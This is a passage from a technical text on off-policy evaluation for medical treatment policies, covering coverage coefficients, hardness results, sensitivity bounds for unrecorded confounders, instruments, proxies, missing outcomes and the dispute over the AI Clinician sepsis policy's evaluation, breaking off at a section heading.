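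Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how such a coefficient enters the error. In large samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat V-V(\pi_e)|\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $n$ the number of logged steps. If $C$ is four times as large, the analyst needs four times as much data for the same guarantee. An infinite $C$ leaves no guarantee at all.

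The largest ratio often overstates the coverage problem. Suppose the target policy spends 1% of its time on a state-action combination that makes up 0.01% of the log, and otherwise resembles the clinicians. The largest ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio over the log is only about 2. Amortila and colleagues' bound uses the average when each state-action pair has its own parameter. This average is the second moment of the state-action weights, so $n/C$ is roughly the effective sample size.

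If the value function is linear in some features and those features are Bellman complete, meaning that they can represent every intermediate regression target, the log need only cover the target policy's average features. With a single decision, linearity alone guarantees completeness. In the log where every severe patient got the drug, the ratio $C$ is infinite, but the corresponding coefficient for the additive regression is about 7.7, so the regression would give a fairly precise estimate from a moderate number of patients. However, a small coefficient ensures accuracy only if the model is correct, and here the estimate would converge to 87.5%, which is 15 points too high.

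In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the numerator, which describes where the target policy would go, from the same log. If a state never appears in the log, the estimated coefficient may not account for it.

### Hardness results for linear value functions

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that good features cannot always make up for missing states over a long horizon. This holds even when the value function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features and the logged steps are spread as evenly as possible over those features. Under these conditions, ordinary least squares would work well for a single decision, but with $H$ decisions any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples in the worst case.

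With $d=8$ and $H=13$, each stage has four ordinary states, which the log covers, and one special state, for which the log contains no decisions. The special state's features force its value to be twice the value of taking the first of two actions in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next stage's special state, so the special state's value doubles with every stage further from the end. At the last stage, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 1/8,192. The target policy starts in the first special state, which is therefore worth either 0 or 1. To find out which, the analyst has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.006% of the time, which takes on the order of 67 million samples.

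The proof depends on the special states being absent from the data. If the log included decisions made there, we could answer the question almost immediately from the early-stage rewards. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on linear values and well-spread features, but because it is a worst-case result, it does not imply that a given hospital's log is useless for evaluation. The main version treats the data as separate steps from a chosen distribution, though Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for data from a single policy, under a weaker linearity assumption.

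Off-policy evaluation can still be accurate if Bellman completeness holds or the shift between the logging and target policies is small. Without completeness, one bound on the squared error of a least-squares method contains the product $C_1C_2\cdots C_H$, where each factor measures how far the features at one stage under the target policy exceed those in the log. Over 13 stages, the product is about 3.5 if every factor is 1.1 and 8,192 if every factor is 2.

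LSTDQ solves the regression equations once instead of iterating them, and it returns the correct value of zero in the earlier two-state example where fitted Q-evaluation diverged. Amortila and colleagues offer a finer criterion for LSTDQ, based on a coefficient. They move the average features forward using the best linear prediction of the next features, and the coefficient measures how well the log covers the result. In Wang and colleagues' example, the predicted features double at each stage while the real ones stay the same size, which explains why evaluation needs exponentially many samples. When the coefficient is small, LSTDQ requires only that the value function be linear, and completeness is not needed.

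With an unlimited horizon, the problem can be worse. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) constructs a case with well-spread features in which no finite number of samples is enough to estimate the policy's value accurately.

Even good coverage of states and actions is not always enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct problems where the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy and the analyst knows that the value function is one of two candidates. Learning a good policy still takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and they extend the argument to evaluation. The difficulty arises because the log includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. When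 the data come from actual policies, the number of samples needed can instead grow exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon. Patients described by dozens of continuous measurements can be in a practically unlimited number of states, so a bounded coefficient alone would not justify trusting an estimate for them.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who does not want to extrapolate can report a range. Khan and colleagues split the target policy's value into a part that the log identifies and a part that it does not. If a share $u$ of the policy's cases have no logged counterpart, and the other cases have average outcome $m$, then

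$$V(\pi_e)=(1-u)\,m+u\,q,$$

where $q$ is the unknown average outcome of the uncovered cases. If survival scores 1 and death 0, $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 20% of the target policy's cases have no logged counterpart and that 75% of patients in the other cases survive. The policy's overall survival rate is then at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, if none of the uncovered patients survive, and at most 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, if all of them do. If clinicians achieve 0.78, we cannot tell from the log which policy is better. The new policy is better only if more than 90% of the uncovered patients would survive under it, which may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out from the log.

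The range has width $u$, the uncovered share, however many patients the log contains. The upper limit would fall below 0.78, showing that the policy is worse than the clinicians, only if $u$ were below 12%. In sequential problems, small gaps add up. If each decision has a 2% chance of taking a patient outside the logged cases, about 23% of patients will have left them after 13 decisions.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

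Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Let $m(x)$ be the expected outcome of an action for a patient with measurements $x$. A smoothness (Lipschitz) assumption says that

$$|m(x)-m(x')|\le L\,\operatorname{dist}(x,x'),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly outcomes can change. Each uncovered patient's outcome then has to lie within $L$ times the distance from every covered patient's expected outcome.

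In the worked example, suppose each uncovered patient is 0.1 away, on a severity scale, from covered patients who survive at 75%. With $L=1$, between 65% and 85% of the uncovered patients would survive. The policy's value would then lie between 0.73 and 0.77, so the clinicians' 0.78 is now better. With $L=1.5$, the policy's value could be as high as 0.78. The conclusion requires $L$ to be below 1.5, and someone who knows the disease can consider whether survival could change faster than that with severity.

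Khan and colleagues recommend using the method this way rather than committing to one value of $L$. The steepest slope among covered patients gives a minimum for $L$, but outcomes may change faster among uncovered patients. This is a serious worry in intensive care, where clinicians may always treat certain patients because those patients would deteriorate quickly without treatment.

A monotonicity assumption may be easier to judge. If all the uncovered patients are sicker than the covered ones, and sicker patients never do better under the same treatment, then at most 75% of the uncovered patients survive. The policy's value is therefore at most 0.75, which is again below the clinicians' value.

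Khan and colleagues tested the smoothness bounds on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen featured articles at random. They kept only the visits consistent with a more selective policy and evaluated policies that showed some users articles outside that selection. With $L=1$, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. The full randomised data showed that a fitted model alone overestimated the policies' click rates. In a second test, small values of $L$ were inconsistent with the fitted outcomes as the sample grew, so the data can sometimes show that the chosen $L$ is too small.

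The method handles single decisions and requires known behaviour probabilities. It also works poorly with many measurements. With five measurements, halving the error in the estimated bound takes about 128 times as much data in the worst case, and each additional measurement doubles that figure.

### Changing the weights or the policy

Trimming weights reduces variance but changes what is being estimated. In the original vasopressor log, untreated severe patients had a weight of 10. Capping it at 5 lowers the estimated survival rate from 72.5% to 60%, because it halves the severe patients' contribution. Dropping severe patients altogether gives 95%, which is correct only for stable patients.

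Changing the policy and then evaluating the changed version is more honest. Sachdeva and colleagues consider forbidding every action that the behaviour policy never took and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This restores coverage, but it excludes actions even when they worked well for very similar cases, and the system must consult the old policy whenever it makes a decision. The researchers found that searching only among policies with a small support divergence was particularly effective. This limits the use of unsupported actions without banning them. In a hospital, both approaches keep the new policy close to current practice, which limits how much the policy can improve on that practice.

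Making the policy stochastic has a similar drawback. Suppose the hospital assigns a random half of its patients to the new policy and the rest to current practice. In the worked example, the value of this mixture lies between 0.69 and 0.79, a range half as wide as the one for the new policy alone. But the mixture exceeds current practice's value of 0.78 only if the new policy does, so its ranking against current practice is just as uncertain.

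Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for poorly supported actions, or judge each policy by a lower bound on its value. In the worked example, the policy would score 0.60, below the clinicians. Pessimism is a sensible rule for deciding what to deploy, but its scores are deliberately low and do not estimate a policy's value, so it can reject a policy that would have saved lives. Steier recommends checking coverage before any policy improvement. If the log fails the check, the analyst should report intervals and hold off on deployment until more data are available.

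Another option is to share information between actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies recommendation systems, where the catalogue can be so large that most items are rare or absent in the log for a given type of user. Its structured reward model links items through shared hidden factors, so data on one item inform predictions about others. This method learns good policies without a log that covers every item, but it relies on the assumed structure where data are missing.

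### Choosing the logging policy

All of these remedies apply to data that have already been logged. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask how an organisation should collect data when it knows it will want to evaluate other policies later. They study single decisions with rewards of 0 or 1 and choose the behaviour policy that minimises the error of importance sampling.

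If the designer knows neither the future target policy nor the rewards, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best worst-case error. If the designer knows only the target policy, the best choice is to run that policy. If the designer also knows each action's expected reward $r(s,a)$, the best logging probabilities are

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)\propto\pi_e(a\mid s)\sqrt{r(s,a)}.$$

In Douglas and colleagues' example, the first of two actions succeeds 90% of the time and the second 10%. The variances per logged decision in this table follow from their formula.

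| Target policy takes the first action | Best logging probability for it | Variance, best logging | Variance, logging with the target policy | Variance, uniform logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 96% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 10% of the time | 25% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For the first target policy, uniform logging needs about seven times as much data as the best design. The gap widens with the number of actions. In a simulation with 10,000 actions and a target policy that used only 10 of them, 1,000 logged decisions from a personalised policy gave about the same accuracy as 100,000 uniform ones. Only about one in 1,000 uniform decisions would involve an action that the target policy takes.

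The advice to favour high-reward actions applies to plain importance sampling, where a success adds a large weighted reward to the sum and a failure adds nothing. A doubly robust estimator with an accurate reward model would subtract the expected reward first, leaving only the unpredictable part of the outcome. That part is equally large for both actions in the example, so the best policy for collecting data would be the target policy. Douglas and colleagues leave estimators with a reward model to future work.

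Logging a very rare action can make an importance sampling estimate less accurate than never taking that action. In the vasopressor example with 1,000 patients, withholding the drug from at least 0.4% of severe patients guarantees a lower mean squared error than never withholding it. At 0.1%, the standard error is about 50 points, while never withholding the drug would cause a bias of 25 points. Never withholding it would therefore give the smaller error on average, but the log would contain no information about untreated severe patients. A larger log would also reduce the variance but not the bias.

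When the designer expects to compare several policies, each action's logging probability should be proportional to the root mean square of its probabilities under those policies. This gives extra weight to actions that one policy would use heavily. If the only target policy always recommends one action per state, the optimal design is to run that policy, which a hospital wants to avoid. A hospital could still randomise between doses that its clinicians consider equally acceptable and record the probabilities. This would improve later estimates for policies that choose among those doses, but not for policies that recommend other doses.

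## When an unrecorded factor drove the logged decisions

A hospital that randomised doses would get coverage and would also know that no unrecorded factor had influenced the choice of dose. In ordinary practice, clinicians often act on things that nobody writes down, and some of these also affect the outcome. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which complicates sepsis and can also delay the diagnosis of sepsis and so the antibiotics.

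### A reversed ranking

Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, but the record does not show which half. Clinicians can tell at the bedside, and they treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among 1,000 patients, this happens:

| Severity (unrecorded) | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
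| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both groups. Overall mortality would be 22.5% if clinicians treated everyone and 30% if they treated no one. But the analyst sees only the bottom row, where mortality is 33% with treatment and 18% without.

None of the three families of estimator corrects the bias from an unrecorded factor that drove the logged decisions. In the vasopressor log without its severity column, importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and estimates 33% mortality for treating everyone. A fitted model and the doubly robust estimator give the same figure, and all three estimate 18% for treating no one. The 33% estimate is too high because it rests on the assumption that the untreated patients would also have died at that rate if treated. Only 12% of them would have, because most were mildly ill.

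More data would again only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. The apparent harm from treatment would stay at 15 percentage points, while the true effect is a benefit of 7.5 points.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, use a similar example of healthy and sick patients to explain a pattern in sepsis research. In several studies, the methods used to justify learned policies also gave a high estimated value to a zero-drug policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors. One of those learned policies was the disputed AI Clinician. Hidden severity would produce this pattern, but so could a small effective sample size or a badly chosen reward, so the pattern does not prove confounding.

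### Why the log cannot rule out a hidden factor

A second hospital could have exactly the same records as the first if its clinicians decided by tossing a coin and the treatment were harmful, raising the death rate from 18% to 33%. Any statistical test would give the same result for both hospitals, even though the treatment reduces deaths in the first and increases them in the second. Recording more variables limits how much a hidden factor could matter, but both explanations remain possible within each group of patients whose records are identical.

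Without further assumptions, the log gives only a range for mortality if everyone were treated. Of the 1,000 patients, 165 died after treatment, and the 500 untreated patients might all have survived it or all have died, so mortality would be between 16.5% and 66.5%. If no one were treated, it would be between 9% and 59%. When there is one choice between two treatments, ranges of this kind always overlap, so they can never show which treatment is better.

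### Limiting the hidden factor's influence

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst assumes a limit, $\Gamma\ge1$, on how far the factor $u$ can shift the odds of treatment. In the version that Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use,

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\bigl(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\bigr)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\bigl(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\bigr)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

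The denominator is the odds of the action given the record, which the analyst can estimate. The numerator is the odds given both the record and $u$. If $\Gamma=1$, the factor has no influence. In the severity example, the odds are 1 given the record and 4 for severe patients, so the actual $\Gamma$ is 4.

The limit on the odds also limits the correct importance weight of each patient:

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\left(\frac1{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)\;\le\;\frac1{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)}\;\le\;1+\Gamma\left(\frac1{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

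In the example, the weights can be anywhere between $1+1/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma$, but must still average 2. With $\Gamma=2$, the most favourable case for treatment gives each of the 165 patients who died a weight of 1.5, for a mortality of 24.8%. The least favourable case gives them a weight of 3, for a mortality of 49.5%.

| $\Gamma$ | Mortality if everyone is treated | Mortality if no one is treated |
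|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 27.5% to 41.3% | 15% to 22.5% |
| 2 | 24.8% to 49.5% | 13.5% to 27% |
| 4 | 20.6% to 58.1% | 11.3% to 45% |
| No limit | 16.5% to 66.5% | 9% to 59% |

The two intervals first touch at $\Gamma=1.83$, so an analyst could report that withholding treatment looks better unless an unrecorded variable shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.83 or more. Sensitivity analysis can show in this way that a ranking is fragile, but it cannot recover the correct one. At the actual value of $\Gamma=4$, each interval contains its policy's true value, but the intervals are too wide to rank the policies.

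Namkoong and colleagues instead define $\Gamma$ by comparing the odds of treatment for two patients who have the same record but different values of $u$. The odds are 4 for a severe patient and 0.25 for a mild one, so the same confounding has a $\Gamma$ of 16 under their definition. Readers need to know which definition a study uses before they can judge whether its $\Gamma$ is large.

### Why sequences are worse

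Namkoong and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to show the effect of repeated decisions. Half of the patients have a hidden factor that guarantees a good outcome, the other half always do badly, and treatment makes no difference to anyone. The factor slightly raises the chance of treatment at each decision. With $\Gamma=2$ on the paper's scale, patients with the factor are treated 59% of the time and the others 41%.

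The true value of always treating is 50%. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation estimates it at 59% with one decision, 85% with five and 99% with 13. Each further treatment makes it a little more likely that the patient has the factor, so nearly all the patients who received 13 treatments in a row have it. Among patients treated at all $H$ decisions, the odds of a good outcome are $\Gamma^{H/2}$. A bias that would be tolerable in a study of one decision can therefore make the evaluation of a long treatment policy meaningless.

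### Confounding at one decision

Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that a hidden factor affects only one known decision. This assumption is meant for cases where an expert makes the first choice using unrecorded information and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

The logged data don't show how patients who did not get an action would have fared with it. The method estimates a lower limit for this outcome using a regression that penalizes predictions more for being too high than for being too low. If $z$ is the outcome minus the prediction, the penalty is $\tfrac12z^2$ when $z$ is positive and $\tfrac12\Gamma z^2$ when it is negative, so the fitted value falls below the average. In the severity example, 67% of treated patients survived. With $\Gamma=2$ on this scale, the regression gives 50%, the lowest survival rate the untreated patients could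 have had with treatment. If everyone is treated, survival is then at least the average of the two figures, or about 59%. For a sequence of decisions, the method first multiplies each outcome by the importance weights of the later decisions.

They tested the bounds on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, eight combinations of treatments and at most five decisions. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was better, but the simulated clinicians tended to give them to patients who were going to do well anyway, so standard estimates exaggerated the benefit. In one test the actual $\Gamma$ was 5, so the chance of antibiotics was 69% for one group and 31% for the other. The new bounds ranked the policies correctly for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A naive bound, which multiplies or divides every weight by $\Gamma$, stopped doing so at 1.75.

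A second simulation compared two policies for treating children with autism who speak very little. The adaptive policy started with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who were slow to respond. The other policy used the device throughout. Clinicians gave the scarce devices to the children they expected to benefit. In one version of the simulation, the adaptive policy was worse, but standard evaluation rated it higher. With $\Gamma=2$, the lower bound showed that confounding could account for the whole apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better and there was no confounding. The lower bound supported that conclusion for values of $\Gamma$ up to 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the naive bound.

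These results are encouraging, but both simulators satisfied the one-decision assumption by design. The assumption is plausible for a first dose of antibiotics. It is much harder to defend for vasopressors, because clinicians adjust the dose every few hours and can respond each time to cues that aren't recorded. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the patient's appearance and the clinician's overall impression among such cues in intensive care. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would require a new method. Their estimator also uses importance weights, and they found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

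### Confounding at every decision

Kallus and Zhou allow a hidden factor to influence every decision in a process that continues indefinitely. They start from the balance equation for state-occupancy ratios, but replace each known action probability with any value that $\Gamma$ permits. Many sets of ratios can then satisfy the equation, and the lowest and highest policy values they give are the ends of an interval. They prove that the interval is sharp, meaning that every value in it is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Testing one candidate set of ratios takes a simple linear program, but finding the ends of the interval is much harder, and for larger problems they use an approximate search.

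The method was tested only in small simulations. In a random walk between two states, the hidden factor changed the chance of the first action from one in four to three in four, although the two actions looked equally common in the log. With $\Gamma$ set to its actual value of 3, the interval contained the true value for every set of transition probabilities tested. In a nine-square grid with a hidden wind, the intervals stabilized as the log grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, and small-sample bias was greater at larger values of $\Gamma$.

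They could bound confounding at every step, but Namkoong and colleagues could not. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, traces the difference to how long the hidden factor lasts. If the factor is drawn independently at each step, the recorded states still form a Markov process, and the analyst can bound each step separately. Bruns-Smith builds this into fitted Q-evaluation by choosing, in each round, the least favourable weights that $\Gamma$ allows while keeping their average correct.

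The earlier example had 13 decisions, with 98.3% survival per step and 50% agreement with clinicians. With $\Gamma=2$ on Kallus and Zhou's scale, a fresh hidden factor at each step could make the true risk of death at that step anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5 times the apparent risk. Overall survival would then be between 71% and 85%, instead of exactly 80%. If the same factor persists throughout the stay, the errors in the weights multiply, and the correct weight of a trajectory could be up to $1.5^{13}\approx195$ times the assumed one.

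Bruns-Smith considers hidden factors in medicine to be almost always persistent, and gives socio-economic status as an example. Kallus and Zhou say that their assumption also permits a fixed factor of this kind, but Bruns-Smith seems right to read it as excluding one. The assumption requires the ratio between the two policies' state frequencies to be the same for every value of the hidden factor. If clinicians treat richer patients more often, richer and poorer patients will generally spend different amounts of time in each state under the clinicians' policy, so the ratio will differ between them.

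Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, replace $\Gamma$, the limit on a hidden factor's strength, with a limit on how long the factor lasts. They prove sharp bounds for factors that act within a single stage, such as a brief flare of symptoms. In their hypothetical cohort of a million patients with HIV, clinicians make two treatment decisions, and a hidden factor may affect both the first decision and the viral load at the next visit. Their figures imply an average count of CD4 immune cells between 140 and 156 if clinicians always treat and between 94 and 110 if they never do, so always treating is better however strong the hidden factor is.

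The example is favourable because it allows no confounding of the second decision or of the final cell count. In the 13-step example, unlimited confounding at every step would give a survival interval from almost 0% to 90%. Alvarez and Ferrando also exclude lasting factors such as chronic frailty, and they treat the distribution of the data as known, so sampling error would add further uncertainty.

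### Choosing a value for Γ

The data do not determine $\Gamma$ either. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls the choice of $\Gamma$ an unresolved issue and illustrates two ways to calibrate it. In the first, an analyst leaves out a recorded variable, such as blood pressure, sees how far this shifts the estimated odds of treatment, and asks whether anything unrecorded could matter more. This gives a sense of scale, but an unrecorded variable could still have a larger effect than the strongest recorded one. The second uses an instrument, a source of variation in treatment that is unrelated to the patient's condition.

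Reporting the $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion fails is usually more informative than defending one value, because clinicians can then judge whether a factor of that strength is plausible. In the severity example, they would know that severely ill patients are far more likely to get treatment, so they would not trust a ranking that fails at $\Gamma = 1.83$.

### The E-value

The E-value is a simpler measure for a single treatment and outcome. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the observed result. They measure strength by risk ratios, after adjusting for the recorded variables. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

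$$\text{E-value}=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

The formula comes from a limit on the bias. Let $RR_{EU}$ be the largest ratio between the treatment groups in how common any level of the hidden factor is, and $RR_{UD}$ the largest ratio in outcome risk between levels of the factor. The factor can change the observed risk ratio by at most

$$B=\frac{RR_{EU}\,RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU}+RR_{UD}-1}.$$

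Setting both ratios equal and solving $B=RR$ gives the E-value. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) derives the limit $B$ without assuming anything about the hidden factor's form.

In the severity example, the observed risk ratio is 33/18 = 1.83, so the E-value is 3.07. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients and raises mortality up to eightfold, and both of these ratios exceed the E-value. Together they give $B=32/11=2.9$, so the true risk ratio, which is 0.75 in this example, could have been as low as 1.83/2.9 = 0.63.

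VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed ones (95% interval 1.8 to 8.7). The E-value is about 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of the interval. They also report that breastfeeding's association with childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while its association with ovarian cancer had a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. The leukaemia association is less likely to be due to chance, but a weaker hidden factor could explain it.

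An E-value is hard to interpret unless you know what the study adjusted for. A value of 3 is reassuring if the study adjusted for good measures of severity, and much less so if it did not. An unrecorded factor stronger than the E-value might still not explain the result, for instance because it is rare. A study of a learned rule for starting vasopressin in septic shock reports an E-value, but the formula covers a single comparison of risks and does not account for how hidden influences accumulate over a sequence of decisions.

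### Instruments

Rawat lists instruments and proxy variables among the options when the recorded variables are not enough. Both can sometimes recover a true effect instead of a range, but each replaces the assumption of no hidden factor with other assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the logged data.

An instrument is a variable that affects treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose patients arrive at random during one of two shifts. The first shift treats 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients, as before, and the second treats 100% and 40%. Mortality is 25.5% on the first shift and 24% on the second. The second shift treats 20 percentage points more patients and its mortality is 1.5 points lower, so treatment lowers mortality by an estimated 1.5/0.20 = 7.5 points. This is the correct effect, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing severity.

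The calculation fails if the second shift also has more nurses. If better nursing saves one more patient in 100, the estimated benefit becomes 12.5 points, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from these records. The analyst can check that the shifts treat different shares of their patients, but not that they are alike in every other way that matters.

Even a valid instrument lets the analyst estimate the benefit only for patients whose treatment it changes. If the second shift had treated 100% of severe patients and still 20% of mild ones, the estimate would be 10 points, the benefit for severe patients alone. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst may need a new instrument at every stage. Alvarez and Ferrando cite work that uses time-varying instruments to improve treatment rules, and other work that uses binary instruments to derive a partial ranking of policies. These instruments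 narrow the possibilities but don't give every policy an exact value.

### Proxy variables and proximal methods

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of comorbidity indices, which count a patient's other illnesses, as proxies for frailty. Adding a proxy to the model is not enough to correct for the hidden factor. Suppose a triage nurse records that 90% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients look unwell, and the treating clinicians never see these notes. Adjusting for the notes changes the estimated mortality from 33% to 28.5% with treatment and from 18% to 22.2% without it, so withholding treatment still appears better.

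Proximal methods use two proxies together. Suppose the record also shows whether a patient has been in hospital before, and that this is related to the nurse's note and to survival only through severity. Among treated patients, the analyst sees the following:

| Treated patients | Looked unwell | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier admission | 83% | 36.5% |
| No earlier admission | 62% | 26% |

The analyst looks for a bridge function, which assigns one number $h_1$ to patients who looked unwell and another, $h_0$, to the rest, so that the average matches mortality in both rows:

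$$0.83\,h_1+0.17\,h_0=0.365,\qquad 0.62\,h_1+0.38\,h_0=0.26.$$

The solution is $h_1=0.45$ and $h_0=-0.05$. The average of these values among patients of a given severity equals that group's mortality with treatment, although the values themselves are not mortality rates, since one is negative. 55% of all patients looked unwell, so mortality if everyone is treated is 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.05 = 22.5%, which is correct.

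This works only if the proxies meet strict conditions. If an earlier admission itself raises the risk of death, or if clinicians read the nurse's note before choosing the treatment, the bridge function will generally be wrong. The proxies must also vary enough to reflect every relevant difference in the hidden factor, a condition called completeness. A note with two possible values can distinguish two levels of severity but generally not three, and because severity is unrecorded, the analyst does not know how many levels matter. Kallus and Zhou note that one such approach, which uses past and future states as proxies, in effect needs a proxy for every hidden confounder.

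### Outcomes missing for unrecorded reasons

A similar bias arises when the treatment decisions are unconfounded but some outcomes are missing. Suppose 70% of patients feel well after a treatment. If 90% of those patients return a questionnaire but only 50% of the others do, 81% of the returned forms will report feeling well, and surveying more patients would not correct this figure.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, study patients who drop out permanently. If recorded information fully explains who leaves, then under the usual conditions standard value estimates remain unbiased. If leaving also depends on the unseen next state or reward, the estimates can be biased. The observed data cannot show which case applies, so the analyst must judge from knowledge of the setting. In sepsis records, patients who die have shorter trajectories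 and tend to have worse organ-failure scores before death. An analysis that uses those scores as the outcome and ignores the early endings can therefore underestimate the effect of treatment.

They weight each remaining record by the inverse of its probability of being observed. In the questionnaire example, dividing by 0.9 and 0.5 restores the correct 70%. Those probabilities are hard to estimate because they depend on the missing answers. Estimating them usually requires a shadow variable, which is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, is unrelated to whether anyone recorded it.

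In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use the patient's next state as the shadow variable, since hospitals often have later laboratory results even when a questionnaire is missing. They fit a bridge function on the patients whose rewards are known, use it to fill in the missing rewards, and then run a version of fitted Q-evaluation. Suppose a later blood test is normal for 90% of patients who feel well and 20% of those who do not. The bridge function is 8/7 for a normal result and −2/7 for an abnormal one. If 69% of all patients have a normal result, the bridge function averages 0.69 × 8/7 − 0.31 × 2/7 = 70% over all patients, which is the share who feel well.

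The method fails if something else both stops patients from answering and affects the next state. For example, a sudden decline after the treatment period could keep a patient from filling in the form and worsen their blood test. The next state must also distinguish all the possible rewards, which is the completeness condition again. To stop errors from compounding, Wei and colleagues assume that the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities falls towards 1 as the trajectory continues. A sepsis policy that always recommends one dose violates this assumption if clinicians follow it half the time, because the ratio is 2 at every step.

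## The AI Clinician and the dispute over its evaluation

The longest-running dispute over off-policy evaluation in medicine concerns a sepsis policy called the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Nature Medicine, 2018) that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". Critics soon noticed that the evaluation also favoured giving no drugs.

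### Learning and testing the policy

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III. They recorded 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and clustered the records into 750 states. They used the same 25 actions and rewards of +100 and −100 as Gottesman and colleagues, with survival measured at 90 days, but set the discount to 0.99. They estimated from the records how patients moved between states after each action, left out actions that clinicians had taken fewer than five times in a state, and computed the best policy for the resulting model.

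They repeated this 500 times, with a different clustering and a different random 80% of the patients each time. For each candidate policy, they applied weighted importance sampling (WIS) to the remaining 20% and used the bootstrap to get a 95% lower bound, then kept the candidate with the highest bound. A bound chosen for being the highest of 500 is likely to be too high, so they tested that candidate on separate data, 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units in Philips's eRI database. eRI has no 90-day outcomes, so they counted deaths in hospital.

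The learned policy recommends a single action in each state, which would have given most patients a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore softened it, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions a total of 1% of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but often very little. Each alternative action has a probability of about 0.0004, so if clinicians chose the recommended dose and an alternative equally often, a patient who got the alternative has a weight about 2,400 times smaller than one who got the recommended dose. After two such disagreements, the weight is more than five million times smaller. The estimate therefore still depends on the patients whose treatment came closest to matching the recommendations throughout. The softening changes the policy very little, since over 18 steps the softened version would follow every recommendation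 83% of the time.

In eRI, the median bootstrap estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for clinicians (54.7 to 58.8). The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for clinicians. The article called for prospective trials before any clinical use, but Wighton wrote in the university's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had predicted the best treatment strategy, which no offline estimate could establish.

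In one check that gives reason for doubt, Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases. An analyst using any of the remaining 33.6% could not have claimed that the AI policy was reliably better.

### What a value of 84.5 implies

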